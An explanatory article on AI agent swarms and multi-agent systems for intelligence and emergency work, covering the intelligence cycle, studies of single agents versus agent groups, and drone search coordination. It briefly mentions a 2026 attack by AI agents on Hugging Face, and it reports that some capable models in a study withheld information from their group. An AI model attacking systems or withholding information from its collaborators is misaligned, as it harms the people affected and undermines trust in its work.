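# Swarms of AI agents for collecting intelligence and acting on it

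## What these systems are and what they are used for

Intelligence is information that someone gathers and interprets so that someone else can make a decision. In *AI and expertise*, an article on the CIA's website, Martin describes this as a delegation, in which an intelligence service gathers and interprets information for a policymaker who cannot sit in on another country's deliberations. Machines now do part of this work. Groups of drones search land and sea. Programs built on large language models read documents, public posts and network records, pass their findings to one another and sometimes act on them, for example by raising an alert, sending a drone for a second look or cutting a computer off from its network.

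Many people call any group of AI agents a swarm, but engineers reserve the word for groups without central direction. The difference matters to whoever buys or oversees one, because a swarm in the narrower sense may lack the single place from which a person can watch and redirect a centrally directed group.

### Agents and groups of agents

An agent is a program or machine that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal. For example, a drone is an agent if it photographs the ground, checks the picture for people, and then either drops lower or flies on depending on the result. A script that downloads the same ten web pages every morning follows a fixed plan, so it is not an agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, makes the same distinction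 and notes that an agent copes with more variety than a fixed procedure, but people often find it less reliable and harder to interpret.

A language-model agent makes its decisions using a large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Software around the model supplies it with observations, carries out the actions it selects (such as searching the web or running code) and records earlier steps. Many such agents run a loop known as ReAct, in which the model writes out a step of reasoning, calls a tool, receives the result and repeats the process until it reaches the goal. Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" only in the sense that the model produces output that would count as planning if it came from a person.

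A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that share an environment and affect one another, regardless of how they coordinate. In a company, one agent might process a new employee's paperwork while others create computer accounts and set up pay. A mistake in the paperwork can then carry over into the payroll.

Some multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, hands the parts to other agents and assembles their results. An orchestrator asked for a survey of flood defences might send one agent to search the literature and another to check the figures. These agents generally do not see the whole task, so, as Reid and colleagues point out, a bad split spoils all the work that follows.

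A swarm is a multi-agent system whose group behaviour comes mainly from local interaction, not from a central plan. In a flock of birds, for example, each bird steers by its neighbours and none leads. In *Swarm intelligence*, Dorigo and Birattari (2007) describe the characteristic property of a swarm as coordinated action without a coordinator or outside controller. Its members are numerous and much alike, and they follow simple rules using only local information. Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, applied the idea to machines. He described swarm robots as doing their task poorly or not at all alone, and as sensing and communicating only over short distances. He thought most people would accept a group of 10 to 20 as a swarm. Most robot football teams don't meet his criteria, because someone assigns each player a role before the match. Şahin meant the criteria to measure how far the term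 applies, and warned against using them as a checklist.

Agents in a swarm can coordinate by leaving marks in a shared environment that other agents read and respond to, without sending each other messages. This is called stigmergy. An ant that has found food lays a chemical trail on the way home; other ants follow the trail and strengthen it, and it fades once the food runs out. Similarly, a drone can mark a square as searched on a shared digital map, and the other drones then avoid it.

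Trails also give the clearest example of emergent behaviour, a group pattern that nobody designed into any single agent and that tests of single agents do not show. *The biological principles of swarm intelligence* (Garnier, Gautrais and Theraulaz, 2007) describes an experiment in which Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues connected an ants' nest to a food source by a bridge with two equal branches. At first the ants chose at random. By chance a few more took one branch, which then carried more of the chemical and attracted still more ants, until most of the traffic used that branch. Each branch became the busier one in about half of the runs. A biologist who examined one ant could not have predicted this lopsided traffic. When one branch was shorter, the colony usually settled on it, because the ants that took it returned sooner and marked it first. The feedback that helps a group find a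 short route can therefore also commit it to an arbitrary one.

The kind of group that AI agents form depends more on how they coordinate than on how many there are. For example, twenty language-model agents reading a set of documents are a centrally directed team if an orchestrator assigns the files and collects the summaries. They are close to a swarm if they post findings where the others can see them and each chooses its next file based on what its neighbours have posted. If they are twenty copies that each read their own files and report to a person, with no contact among them, they are not a multi-agent system. These copies cannot mislead one another, but they may all make the same mistake because they share a model.

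The field uses the term more loosely than this. In *Report on Applied Research Directions and Future Opportunities for Swarm Systems*, a survey for the Australian Army, Hepworth, Yaxley and colleagues (2022) quote an official glossary that defines swarming by large numbers and an "overwhelming effect", without specifying who coordinates. They concede that some modern swarming systems include central coordination. Reid and colleagues apply "collaborative swarm" to language-model agents that have no central control but, quite unlike ants, have different specialities and communicate constantly in all directions. A buyer can therefore learn very little from the label on a product, and more from asking what assigns the work and what the group does when that part fails.

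### From cellular robots to language models

The term "swarm intelligence" comes from a 1989 robotics workshop paper, which Beni and Wang (1993) published as *Swarm Intelligence in Cellular Robotic Systems*. Cellular robots here are large collections of simple, nearly identical machines without central control. Şahin reports that Gerardo Beni coined the phrase as a "buzz word". Researchers studying social insects adopted it, as did programmers who used the insect metaphor to solve optimisation problems, and the term lost much of its connection to robotics. The original subject later became known as "swarm robotics".

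Some of the models behind the term are older than it is. In 1959 the French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced stigmergy to explain how termites build without a supervisor. Each addition changes the shape of the nest, and the new shape prompts the next worker's addition. *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (Reynolds, 1987) describes a way to animate birds for film without scripting every path. Reynolds gave each simulated bird three rules, in falling order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their speed and heading, and stay close to them. These rules produced a convincing flock with no leader. Getting a particular flight was harder, because Reynolds could set the rules but not the outcome, and he complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own!" The computation also grew with the square of the number of birds, so doubling the flock quadrupled the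 work, a limitation that real flocks don't seem to have.

In the 1990s, researchers turned the ant trail into a software method called ant colony optimisation. Artificial ants build routes through a network step by step and leave numerical "pheromone" values that bias later attempts. Dorigo and Di Caro used the method to route data packets, and Dorigo and Birattari describe the results as competitive with the leading algorithms, especially where traffic changed quickly.

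Language-model agents came from a different line of work than classical swarms, whose members are simple and produce clever behavior only by interacting. A language-model agent is complex on its own, takes instructions in ordinary language and can switch between different kinds of tasks. This makes it useful for intelligence work, where much of the material is text.

### The intelligence cycle and the steps agents take over

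The CIA's *The intelligence cycle*, a one-page briefing, describes five steps. In planning and direction, officers list what they know and what they need to find out. Collection means gathering material openly, for instance from newspapers and broadcasts, or secretly, with listening devices and satellites. Processing turns raw material into something an analyst can use, such as a translation or a description of a photograph. Analysis and production means fitting the pieces together and assessing what is happening, why, and what may come next. Dissemination means delivering the answer to the policymaker who asked, and any new question starts the cycle again.

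People still do most of the planning. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) presents a pipeline for measuring what people expose about themselves on social media, in which an analyst plans the work and configures the tools. Software then collects pages from Facebook and LinkedIn, and language-model agents extract their contents. Models in the pipeline also filter out noise, put records from different sources into one format and match accounts that belong to the same person. They can also write up the result at different lengths for different readers.

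Research has focused mainly on the early and middle stages of intelligence work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that 14 dealt chiefly with collection, 12 with analysis, 6 with verification, 4 with decision support and 2 with dissemination. A study could count towards several stages. These counts describe research and don't measure what agencies use. Only four of the studies were mainly about agentic systems, and most of the others used a language model in a more limited role.

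How well the models do depends heavily on the test. Palmieri and colleagues compare two results. On a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 91.25 per cent, while thirty human experts averaged 72.24 per cent. The second test was based on analysts' daily work, and required models to sort 488 articles, search more deeply across 55 web addresses and write a report. No model produced reports on complex attackers that analysts would accept. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may well do better on both tests. But a high score on the multiple-choice test was poor evidence of ability to do the job, and there is no reason to think that newer models have changed this. Checking is the weakest stage. More than twenty of the studies name hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements, as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source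 intelligence system hallucinated.

According to GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in April that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He expected AI tools to draft key judgments, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends, with people still involved. He also expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as the work of AI alone. Neither outlet gives the report's subject or says who checked it, so their accounts are better evidence of the agency's intentions than of what the software can do.

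Faster steps also make it harder to run the cycle in order. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination run at the same time and adjust to one another. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* finds the gains uneven, with video analysis well ahead. If collection speeds up but checking does not, unchecked findings pile up for whoever has to approve them.

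The traditional intelligence cycle ends when the answer arrives, but many agent systems go on to a response. A response is any action taken on a finding, from raising an alert or taking a second look to blocking a computer, sending help or using force.

### Main uses

Aerial surveillance is the most visible use. Groups of drones watch coasts, borders and battlefields, and some are already in service. Hepworth and colleagues report successful military demonstrations with 20 to 250 machines. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) identifies processing and combining drone video, location data, intercepted communications and reports from human sources as a central bottleneck, and considers how language-model agents could take over that work. After floods and earthquakes, drones and ground robots can also search for survivors across areas that rescue crews cannot cover quickly.

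Open-source intelligence (OSINT) uses publicly or commercially available information to meet a specific need. Here agents mainly help with volume, because the relevant material is scattered across millions of pages in many languages.

In cyber defence, agents watch a network for unusual activity and may act before a person has read the alert. The trade outlet ExecutiveBiz cites a July 2026 Congressional Research Service report on agents that detect anomalies and take countermeasures immediately. The idea predates language models. Hepworth and colleagues point to a 2009 demonstration of a swarm-based program that detected and responded to intrusions.

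Espionage is the collection of secret information. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) uses the word for what intelligence officers obtain from "foreign agents", who are people. This can confuse anyone who reads the espionage literature alongside the literature on AI agents. Language-model agents now also take part in espionage through computer networks.

### A flood, ten drones and one duty officer

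In a hypothetical example, a river has flooded 100 square kilometres of towns and farmland. The emergency service has ten drones with cameras and twenty language-model agents that read public posts and incoming emergency reports. One duty officer is in charge and can send rescue crews.

The officer's question is where people need help, and in what order. Drones and reading agents collect; software turns images and messages into places and times; analysis ranks the places by danger; the officer receives a list and sends a boat. The drones could work as a swarm, each keeping clear of ground that its neighbours have covered, or they could follow routes from a central planner. The reading agents could report to an orchestrator or work separately. Before relying on any of this, the officer has to settle a series of questions:

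1. Does the job need thirty agents, or would fewer do it as well?
2. How should the drones divide the area, and what happens to the plan when one of them fails?
3. What should the language-model agents read, and how far can anyone trust what they extract?
4. Several posts mention people on the same roof. Are they from several witnesses, or copies of one post?
5. Which responses may the system take by itself, and which must wait for the officer?
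6. How can agents that each work properly go wrong as a group, as in the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models?
7. What tests should the whole group pass before the flood season, and what should someone monitor while it runs?
8. The flood drones carry no weapons. What rules apply to groups of machines that can use force?
9. What may the system collect about people in distress, and who answers for the harm if an agent acts wrongly?
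10. Which of the claims made for such systems have enough evidence behind them to rely on when lives are at stake?

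## Deciding whether a task needs many agents

The ten drones in the flood example are easy to justify, because one drone cannot photograph two villages at once. The twenty reading agents are harder to justify, because one language-model agent could read all the posts, only more slowly, and would have everything it had read in one place. Agents in a group have to share what they know through messages, which cost money and leave things out. A group is worth having when the benefit of dividing the work outweighs the expense and the lost information.

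### One agent and four kinds of group

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four group arrangements, which differ in which agents communicate with each other and which check the work. Suppose the task is to find out which bridges over a river are still open.

In an independent group, each agent works alone and an aggregator combines their answers. The aggregator in this study pasted the answers together without comparing them or taking a vote, so if one agent reported a washed-out bridge as open, the mistake would go into the result. Such a group is not strictly a multi-agent system, but including it shows what agents can achieve by working in parallel without communicating.

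In a centralised group, an orchestrator gives each worker some of the bridges, reads their results, asks about anything that looks wrong and writes the answer. The workers talk only to the orchestrator. The orchestrator can catch mistakes, but it is also a bottleneck because it has to read everything.

A decentralised group has no orchestrator. Every agent sends its findings to every other agent, they challenge one another over several rounds, and the group chooses an answer by consensus. This is the closest of the four to a swarm, although members of a true swarm hear only from their neighbours.

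A hybrid group keeps the orchestrator and also lets the workers message one another directly.

Suppliers of language models usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts every message twice, because the sender writes it and the receiver reads it. If twenty agents each send a 1,000-token report to an orchestrator, the reports use 40,000 tokens. If each agent instead reads the reports of the other nineteen, the reading alone takes 380,000 tokens per round. All the reports sent to an orchestrator must also fit into its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

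Kim and colleagues measured these averages across all their tests. A turn is one exchange of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | Who checks the work | Turns per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The agent itself | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Nobody | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | The other agents | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | The orchestrator | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and the other agents | 44.3 | 45.2% |

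On average, the best kind of group took more than three times as many turns as a single agent and solved about one more task in a hundred.

### Gains and losses by type of task

The averages combine very different results from different tasks. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of arrangement, model and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. Most groups had three workers. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools, and the researchers matched budgets by allowing a single agent more steps than each member of a group.

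Groups did best on financial analysis. One agent solved 34.9 per cent of the tasks and a centralised group solved 63.1 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. A question about a merger, for example, calls for regulatory news, company filings and an assessment of the effect on operations, none of which depends on the others. The single agent worked through its sources in sequence and did not search widely enough, while the group searched them at the same time and the orchestrator combined the results. Decentralised and hybrid groups did nearly as well. Even the independent groups gained 57 per cent, so parallel search alone accounted for much of the benefit.

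Groups of agents did worst in Minecraft. To make a stone wall in the game, a player looks up the recipe, moves the stones onto a grid and crafts the wall, which took a single agent three turns. A centralised group gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took no time and all of them could already see the inventory. Success fell from 56.8 per cent with one agent to 28.2 per cent with a centralised group. With an independent group it fell to 17.0 per cent, a relative loss of 70.0 per cent. In this kind of planning, each move changes what is available for the next, so an agent with outdated information plans for a situation that no longer exists. Messages between agents also use up some of the limited budget they need to keep track of the game.

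Web research fell in between. Decentralised groups solved 34.7 per cent of the tasks against 31.8 per cent for one agent, a relative gain of 9.2 per cent but fewer than three extra tasks in a hundred. Centralised groups gained almost nothing, and independent groups did 35 per cent worse than a single agent. Several agents can follow different leads, which helps when nobody knows where the answer is. However, they have few ways to check what the others bring back from the open web, and Kim and colleagues found that exchanging messages did much less to settle questions in web research than in finance.

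Using a group had little or no advantage on the remaining benchmarks. The best arrangement gained 5.6 per cent on office work and 1.7 per cent on command-line tasks. On software repair, every kind of group did slightly worse than one agent.

### Error amplification

Error amplification is the factor by which errors grow in a multi-agent system compared with a single agent on the same task. Kim and colleagues put it at 17.2 for independent groups, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones. They estimated these figures from logs of the agents' work, to measure how much extra work coordination failures caused. The effect on final answers was far smaller. Independent groups failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53.4 per cent, a factor of about 1.2.

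The order of the four figures still fits the way the groups work. In an independent group, no agent compares the answers, so every agent's mistakes reach the result. An orchestrator can notice that two workers contradict each other, or that one has forgotten something another established. Omissions of the second kind appeared in 15.8 to 25.2 per cent of single-agent runs, against 8.3 per cent for centralised groups. Checking helps less when the agents share a model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hybrid groups had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which appeared in 12.4 per cent of cases, against 1.8 per cent for centralised groups.

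The amplification figures alone are not a good enough basis for a buyer to choose an arrangement. They did not predict which groups succeeded once Kim and colleagues had controlled for other features of the groups, such as how many turns each needed.

### The 45 per cent rule

Kim and colleagues also found that groups of agents tend to improve results when a single agent succeeds on less than about 45 per cent of tasks, and to worsen them when it succeeds on more. If a single agent already solves 90 tasks out of 100, a group can improve on only the other ten and may fail some of the 90, while the overhead of exchanging messages stays the same.

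The figure comes from a regression, an equation that estimates a configuration's success from features such as the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. Extra agents contribute 0.040, and a second term of −0.236 reduces that contribution as the single agent's score rises. The two cancel out at 0.040 ÷ 0.236, or about 0.17 on the equation's standardised scale, which corresponds to a score of about 45 per cent. When the researchers then checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it correctly predicted in 15 whether the best group would beat one agent. But each check used only 20 tasks, so a typical score could be off by 20 percentage points either way.

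The statistical support is weaker than this record suggests. All 260 configurations come from six benchmarks, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the second term's p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105, and it was no longer statistically significant. The single agent's score remained a significant predictor, but that mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a group. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

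The equation as a whole is also a modest predictor, accounting for a little over a third of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R squared of 0.373). A much simpler version, using only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little predictive power.

The equation was better at ranking arrangements, and correctly predicted the best one for 87 per cent of the configurations held back for testing. But it was wrong about web research with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It predicted each time that the hybrid group would do best, and that group never came first. The 45 per cent rule held up better in the same test. The two Gemini models solved 36 and 34 per cent of the tasks alone, and 50 and 48 per cent in their best groups,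 while GPT-5.2 rose only from 45 to 48 per cent.

Newer models outperform all of these. A single agent may now perform well above the threshold on a task that one agent failed in 2025, so a buyer has to test a single agent again with the model they intend to use.

The study also provides little evidence about large groups. It tested groups of at most nine agents, and doubling a group's size roughly triples the number of turns, according to its fitted curve. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, results peaked at seven agents and then declined. Kim and colleagues didn't train the models to work together, so their results don't show how well a large group trained for teamwork would do.

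### Results from 2026

The most direct test of the rule contradicted it. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, used about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company to compare one agent with a centralised group built from the same model. In the group, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent handled the database and a third advised on company policy. The group did worse than the single agent in twelve of the thirteen combinations of model and business that passed basic technical checks, and tied in the other. In two of those twelve, the single agent solved only about a third of the tasks, so under the rule the group should have done better, but it did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points.

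A customer gives information bit by bit, so an orchestrator cannot split the job in advance as it can with a financial question. Each group of agents also had a token limit, and about three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the group reached it. Without the limit, the group matched the single agent in one of the two low-scoring cases, using 5.5 times the tokens, and still scored lower in the other.

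Yang and Shi's group of agents had a serious design fault. Its orchestrator could not see the descriptions of the database tools that it was telling another agent to use, and only a quarter of its orders to change the database went through as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not repeat the main experiment with it. They also gave a single agent the same routine of planning and reviewing, under the same token limit. In one of the low-scoring cases, this agent solved 36 per cent of the tasks, compared with 34 per cent for the plain agent and 12 per cent for the group. The group's lower score therefore came from dividing the work or from hiding the tools from the orchestrator, not from the extra planning.

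Other studies have found similar results for tasks whose steps depend on one another. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with groups on questions that require several linked steps of reasoning, giving both the same number of thinking tokens. The single agents matched or beat the groups. Tran and Kiela attribute this to information lost in handovers, since a message can contain no more about the problem than its sender knew and usually contains less. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

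A group of agents also has to beat self-consistency, a cheaper method that runs one model several times and takes the most common answer. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with groups designed automatically by software, which consistently did worse at up to ten times the cost. Groups designed by experts did better than the automatic ones and were more cost-effective, so a buyer should ask who designed the group and for what task.

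Decentralised groups depend on their members sharing what they know, and a more capable model does not necessarily share more. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports a test of eight models instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small incentives for sharing helped those models, and explicit communication rules helped those that had failed through lack of skill.

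Adding agents doesn't make the results more dependable either. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), larger groups were no more consistent from one run to the next, so a group could solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. For an emergency service, one successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the system will work in the next flood.

The most recent cost figures come from Yang and Shi, whose groups of agents typically wrote 2.8 to 6.1 times as many tokens as a single agent on the same tasks. At list prices, the groups cost 2.3 to 4.0 times as much, excluding the cost of simulating the customer.

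Comparing single agents and groups on different tasks can make it seem that single agents use more tokens. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as group runs, because the single agents had the type of task that used the most tokens. The group runs still took the longest, which is why the paper recommends reporting time as well as tokens.

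### A decision procedure, and two flood tasks

The evidence supports starting with one agent and making the group prove its worth:

1. List the steps of the task and mark every step that needs the result of another. If most of them do, use one agent.
2. Run one agent several times on a sample of the real work. If it succeeds on more than about 45 per cent, extra agents will probably not improve its answers.
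3. Offer the single agent the budget that the group would have used. It can take more steps, review its own plan, or make several attempts and keep the most common answer.
4. If it still falls short and the work splits into separate parts, try three workers under an orchestrator. A decentralised group is worth a trial when nobody can say in advance where to look. Avoid an independent group unless something else checks its output.
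5. Compare the group with the single agent on the same tasks, counting successes, consistency, tokens and time. Add agents only while the results improve.

A deadline can justify dividing the work among several agents even when one agent gets the answers right. In a flood, for example, a correct answer can come too late. Kim and colleagues measured how many tasks the agents solved, not how soon they finished.

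Suppose 6,000 public posts arrive in the first hours of the flood and an agent needs ten seconds to read each one. A single agent would take almost 17 hours, while twenty agents with 300 posts each would finish in 50 minutes. An agent can usually read one post without having read the others, so the work is easy to divide.

The 45 per cent rule concerns several agents working on the same task. Here each post is a separate task with a single reader, so the rule does not apply, even if one agent reads 90 per cent of posts correctly. It would apply to having three agents debate every post, and is a reason to avoid that.

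The twenty readers still need someone to check and combine their output. If each added its findings to a list, the duty officer would get every misread address along with the correct ones. A centralised arrangement suits this better. Each reader returns a short record with the place, the time, the number of people and a link to the post. Ordinary software groups the records by place, and an orchestrator looks only at those that conflict or lack a location. Keeping the records short prevents them from filling the orchestrator's context window. Before relying on the system, the service should test one agent on a few hundred posts that a person has already sorted, then check whether the full group does as well on the same posts.

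The second task is to plan one evacuation route for a bus from a care home. The choice of bridge determines which roads the bus can use, and the roads determine whether it arrives before the water cuts the shelter off. If one agent chose the bridge, another the roads and a third the shelter, each choice could be sensible and the route could still fail. This resembles the Minecraft tasks, where dividing the work cut success by 39 to 70 per cent depending on the kind of group, although none of these studies tested evacuation planning.

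One agent should therefore plan the whole route, using ordinary route-finding software for the distances and times. Before it starts, other agents can check which roads are open, since each road can be checked separately. If money is left over, the planner can produce several complete routes for comparison. A simple program can then check every stretch of the chosen route against the latest list of closures before the duty officer approves it.

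## Dividing a search among drones

The ten flood drones waste flying time whenever two of them photograph the same ground. The total time wasted this way is simple to calculate, and it is the most that any coordination software can save.

### How much ground ten drones can cover

In the flood example, each drone flies at 15 metres a second and photographs a strip 100 metres wide, known as its swath. Each drone therefore covers 1,500 square metres a second, or 5.4 square kilometres an hour. If their strips never overlap, ten drones cover 54 square kilometres in an hour, or 54 per cent of the flooded area.

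If the drones wander at random, some of their strips will fall on ground that another drone has already photographed. We can estimate the loss by dividing the hour's flying into n small patches, each of area a, scattered at random over a total area A. One patch misses a given house with probability 1 − a/A, and all n patches miss it with probability (1 − a/A)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−na/A) when the patches are small. Here na/A is 0.54, so the drones photograph 1 − e^(−0.54) of the area, or about 42 per cent. The remaining 12 square kilometres of flying repeats earlier work.

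| Drones and time in the air | No overlap | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Ten for one hour | 54% | 42% |
| Seven for one hour (three fail at take-off) | 38% | 31% |
| Ten for half an hour, then seven for half an hour | 46% | 37% |
| Ten for 1 hour 51 minutes | 100% | 63% |

In the first hour, seven perfectly coordinated drones cover less ground than ten uncoordinated ones, so an emergency service with a small budget may gain more from extra drones than from better software. Coordination matters more as the search goes on, because drones searching at random spend more and more of their time on ground already searched. They would take about 4 hours 16 minutes to cover 90 per cent of the area.

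These figures assume that a fresh drone immediately replaces any drone whose battery runs out. Small drones of the kind used in swarms can fly for only about 30 minutes, according to *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025). Ten of them would cover at most 27 square kilometres on one charge. The software may also miss a person on a roof even if a drone has photographed it.

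### Fixed partition

The simplest method settles everything before take-off:

1. A planner divides the map into one piece per drone. For the flood, this could mean ten strips, each 1 kilometre wide and 10 kilometres long.
2. Each drone flies up and down its own strip in lanes 100 metres apart.
3. It reports what it finds and ignores the rest of the map.

The pieces need not be equal. In a Voronoi partition, every point on the map belongs to the drone that starts nearest to it.

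The drones do not need to communicate with one another in flight. If a radio link fails, the search continues as planned, although a drone's findings may not reach the duty officer until it is back in range.

A failed drone does more damage, because nobody searches its strip. If three drones fail at take-off, 30 square kilometres go unsearched while the other seven drones take 1 hour 51 minutes to finish their strips. They could then search the three abandoned strips in another 48 minutes. Dividing the whole map again at the start would take the same total time, 2 hours 39 minutes, ignoring flights between strips, but a drone would reach some people in the abandoned strips sooner. A fixed partition therefore needs regular position reports, so that someone notices a failure, and a way to send the remaining drones new boundaries.

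### Auctions

An auction assigns places one by one as the need arises. Each drone's software calculates a bid, usually the extra distance the drone would have to fly.

1. An auctioneer, which can be a ground computer or one of the drones, announces the places that need a visit.
2. Each drone sends a bid for each place.
3. The auctioneer gives one place to the drone with the lowest bid.
4. The drones recalculate their bids, taking into account what they have already won, and the auction repeats until every place has a drone.

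For example, three drones are flying along a straight river. Drone A is at kilometre 0, drone B at kilometre 7 and drone C at kilometre 15. The duty officer wants a closer look at a farm, a school and a bridge. The first bids, in kilometres, are:

| Place | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm, at kilometre 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| School, at kilometre 9 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Bridge, at kilometre 14 | 14 | 7 | 1 |

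The lowest bid is 1, so drone C gets the bridge. Drone B then gets the school with a bid of 2. Only the farm remains. Drone B was originally the nearest to it, but would now have to fly 5 kilometres back from the school, so its bid rises to 5. Drone C would have to fly 10 kilometres from the bridge. Drone A still bids 4, so it gets the farm. The longest flight is 4 kilometres, which takes about four and a half minutes.

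A quicker version sells all the places at once, using only the first bids. Drone B would then win both the farm and the school and fly 7 kilometres, while drone A did nothing. The last visit would come more than three minutes later, but the auction would need only one round of messages. *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (2018) uses this simpler kind of auction because its drones cannot all reach one another.

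Auctions need a working link between the auctioneer and every bidder. If drone A stops responding on its way to the farm, the auctioneer can offer the farm again, and drone B will win it with its bid of 5. But if only drone A's radio has failed, both drones will visit the farm. If the message announcing the winner gets lost, neither may go. If the auctioneer fails, the drones can only finish the tasks they have already won, unless another drone takes over as auctioneer.

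### Digital pheromones

The digital version of the ants' chemical trail is a map with numbers on it. *Non-Markovian and Collective Search Strategies* (2023) describes two kinds of mark: repulsive ones for areas that a drone has visited and attractive ones for targets it has detected. A simple search could work like this:

1. Software divides the map into squares, all with a value of zero.
2. A drone that photographs a square adds a repulsive mark. If it detects a possible survivor, it also adds an attractive one.
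3. Before each move, a drone compares the squares around it and heads for the one with the weakest repulsive mark or the strongest attractive one.
4. The marks fade with time, so that drones return to ground they searched long ago.

The drones need the same map, or at least similar copies. The map can be kept on a central server, which requires a link to every drone, or each drone can keep its own copy and exchange updates with those nearby. *Real-Time Distributed Infrastructure-free Searching and Target Tracking via Virtual Pheromones* (Mathew and Nowzari, 2023) combines a fully distributed version of the map with a separate rule for choosing which targets to track, and tests the combination in simulation and then on lighter-than-air robots. The rule matters because attractive marks alone can draw too many drones to one find, as the ants crowded onto one branch of their bridge.

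Drones can also serve as the marks themselves. In *Exploration and Coverage with Swarms of Settling Agents* (2022), some drones settle and act as beacons that guide the others, which saves battery power. This method suits continuous watching of an area better than a single sweep.

When a drone fails, its unsearched squares stay unmarked on the map, and its neighbours gradually move into them. No one has to detect the failure or reassign the work, but there is no guarantee of when a neighbour will arrive. When a link between drones fails, their copies of the map stop matching, and drones search squares that others have already covered.

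### Consensus between neighbours

Consensus methods keep the bids and remove the auctioneer. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, introduced two widely used versions. In one, each drone claims a single task at a time. In the other, it claims an ordered list of tasks, known as a bundle. The single-task version works as follows:

1. Each drone keeps a table of the best bid it knows of for every place, and of the drone that made it.
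2. It claims the best place for which its own bid beats the one in the table.
3. It sends any changes to the drones within range, which can pass them on.
4. If a better bid arrives for the place it has claimed, it gives up the claim and chooses again.

In the river example, the three drones would immediately claim different places, so they would have no conflicts to resolve. If the farm were the only place on the list, all three would claim it, and drones A and C would drop their claims once they received drone B's bid of 3.

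Every claim has to reach every drone eventually, though the drones don't all have to be in range of one another. Until a claim has reached them all, two drones may fly to the same place. When a drone fails, its claims remain in the others' tables, so the system needs a rule for deleting a drone's claims when it has been silent too long.

Bundles make lost messages more harmful. A long bundle lets a drone plan an efficient route when the link is good, but when the link is poor, the tables fill up with outdated claims. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026), two methods that settle claims by exchanging scores produced the least total travel under message loss when each robot planned only two tasks ahead. A third method, in which each robot also predicts what the others will do, still benefited from longer bundles.

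### Performance with poor radio contact

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared six methods in a simulation where four robots had to visit ten known places on a grid. The simulation covered 500 scenarios under 25 communication conditions. As communication got worse, three of the methods stopped producing usable or stable plans before departure, including the version of the bundle method designed for irregular messages. Two remained stable throughout. In both, each robot plans for several members of the team from the information it has, so it depends less on every message getting through.

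One of the two, known as DMCHBA, also sent the fewest messages and needed about 5 milliseconds of computing in the main test, compared with 1.3 seconds for the most demanding method. That method, which evolves complete team plans by trial and error, finished only about 1 per cent sooner than DMCHBA when messages were being lost. DMCHBA looks like the better choice for small drones with weak processors, although it was tested with four robots on a grid without obstacles, and a real flood would be much more complex.

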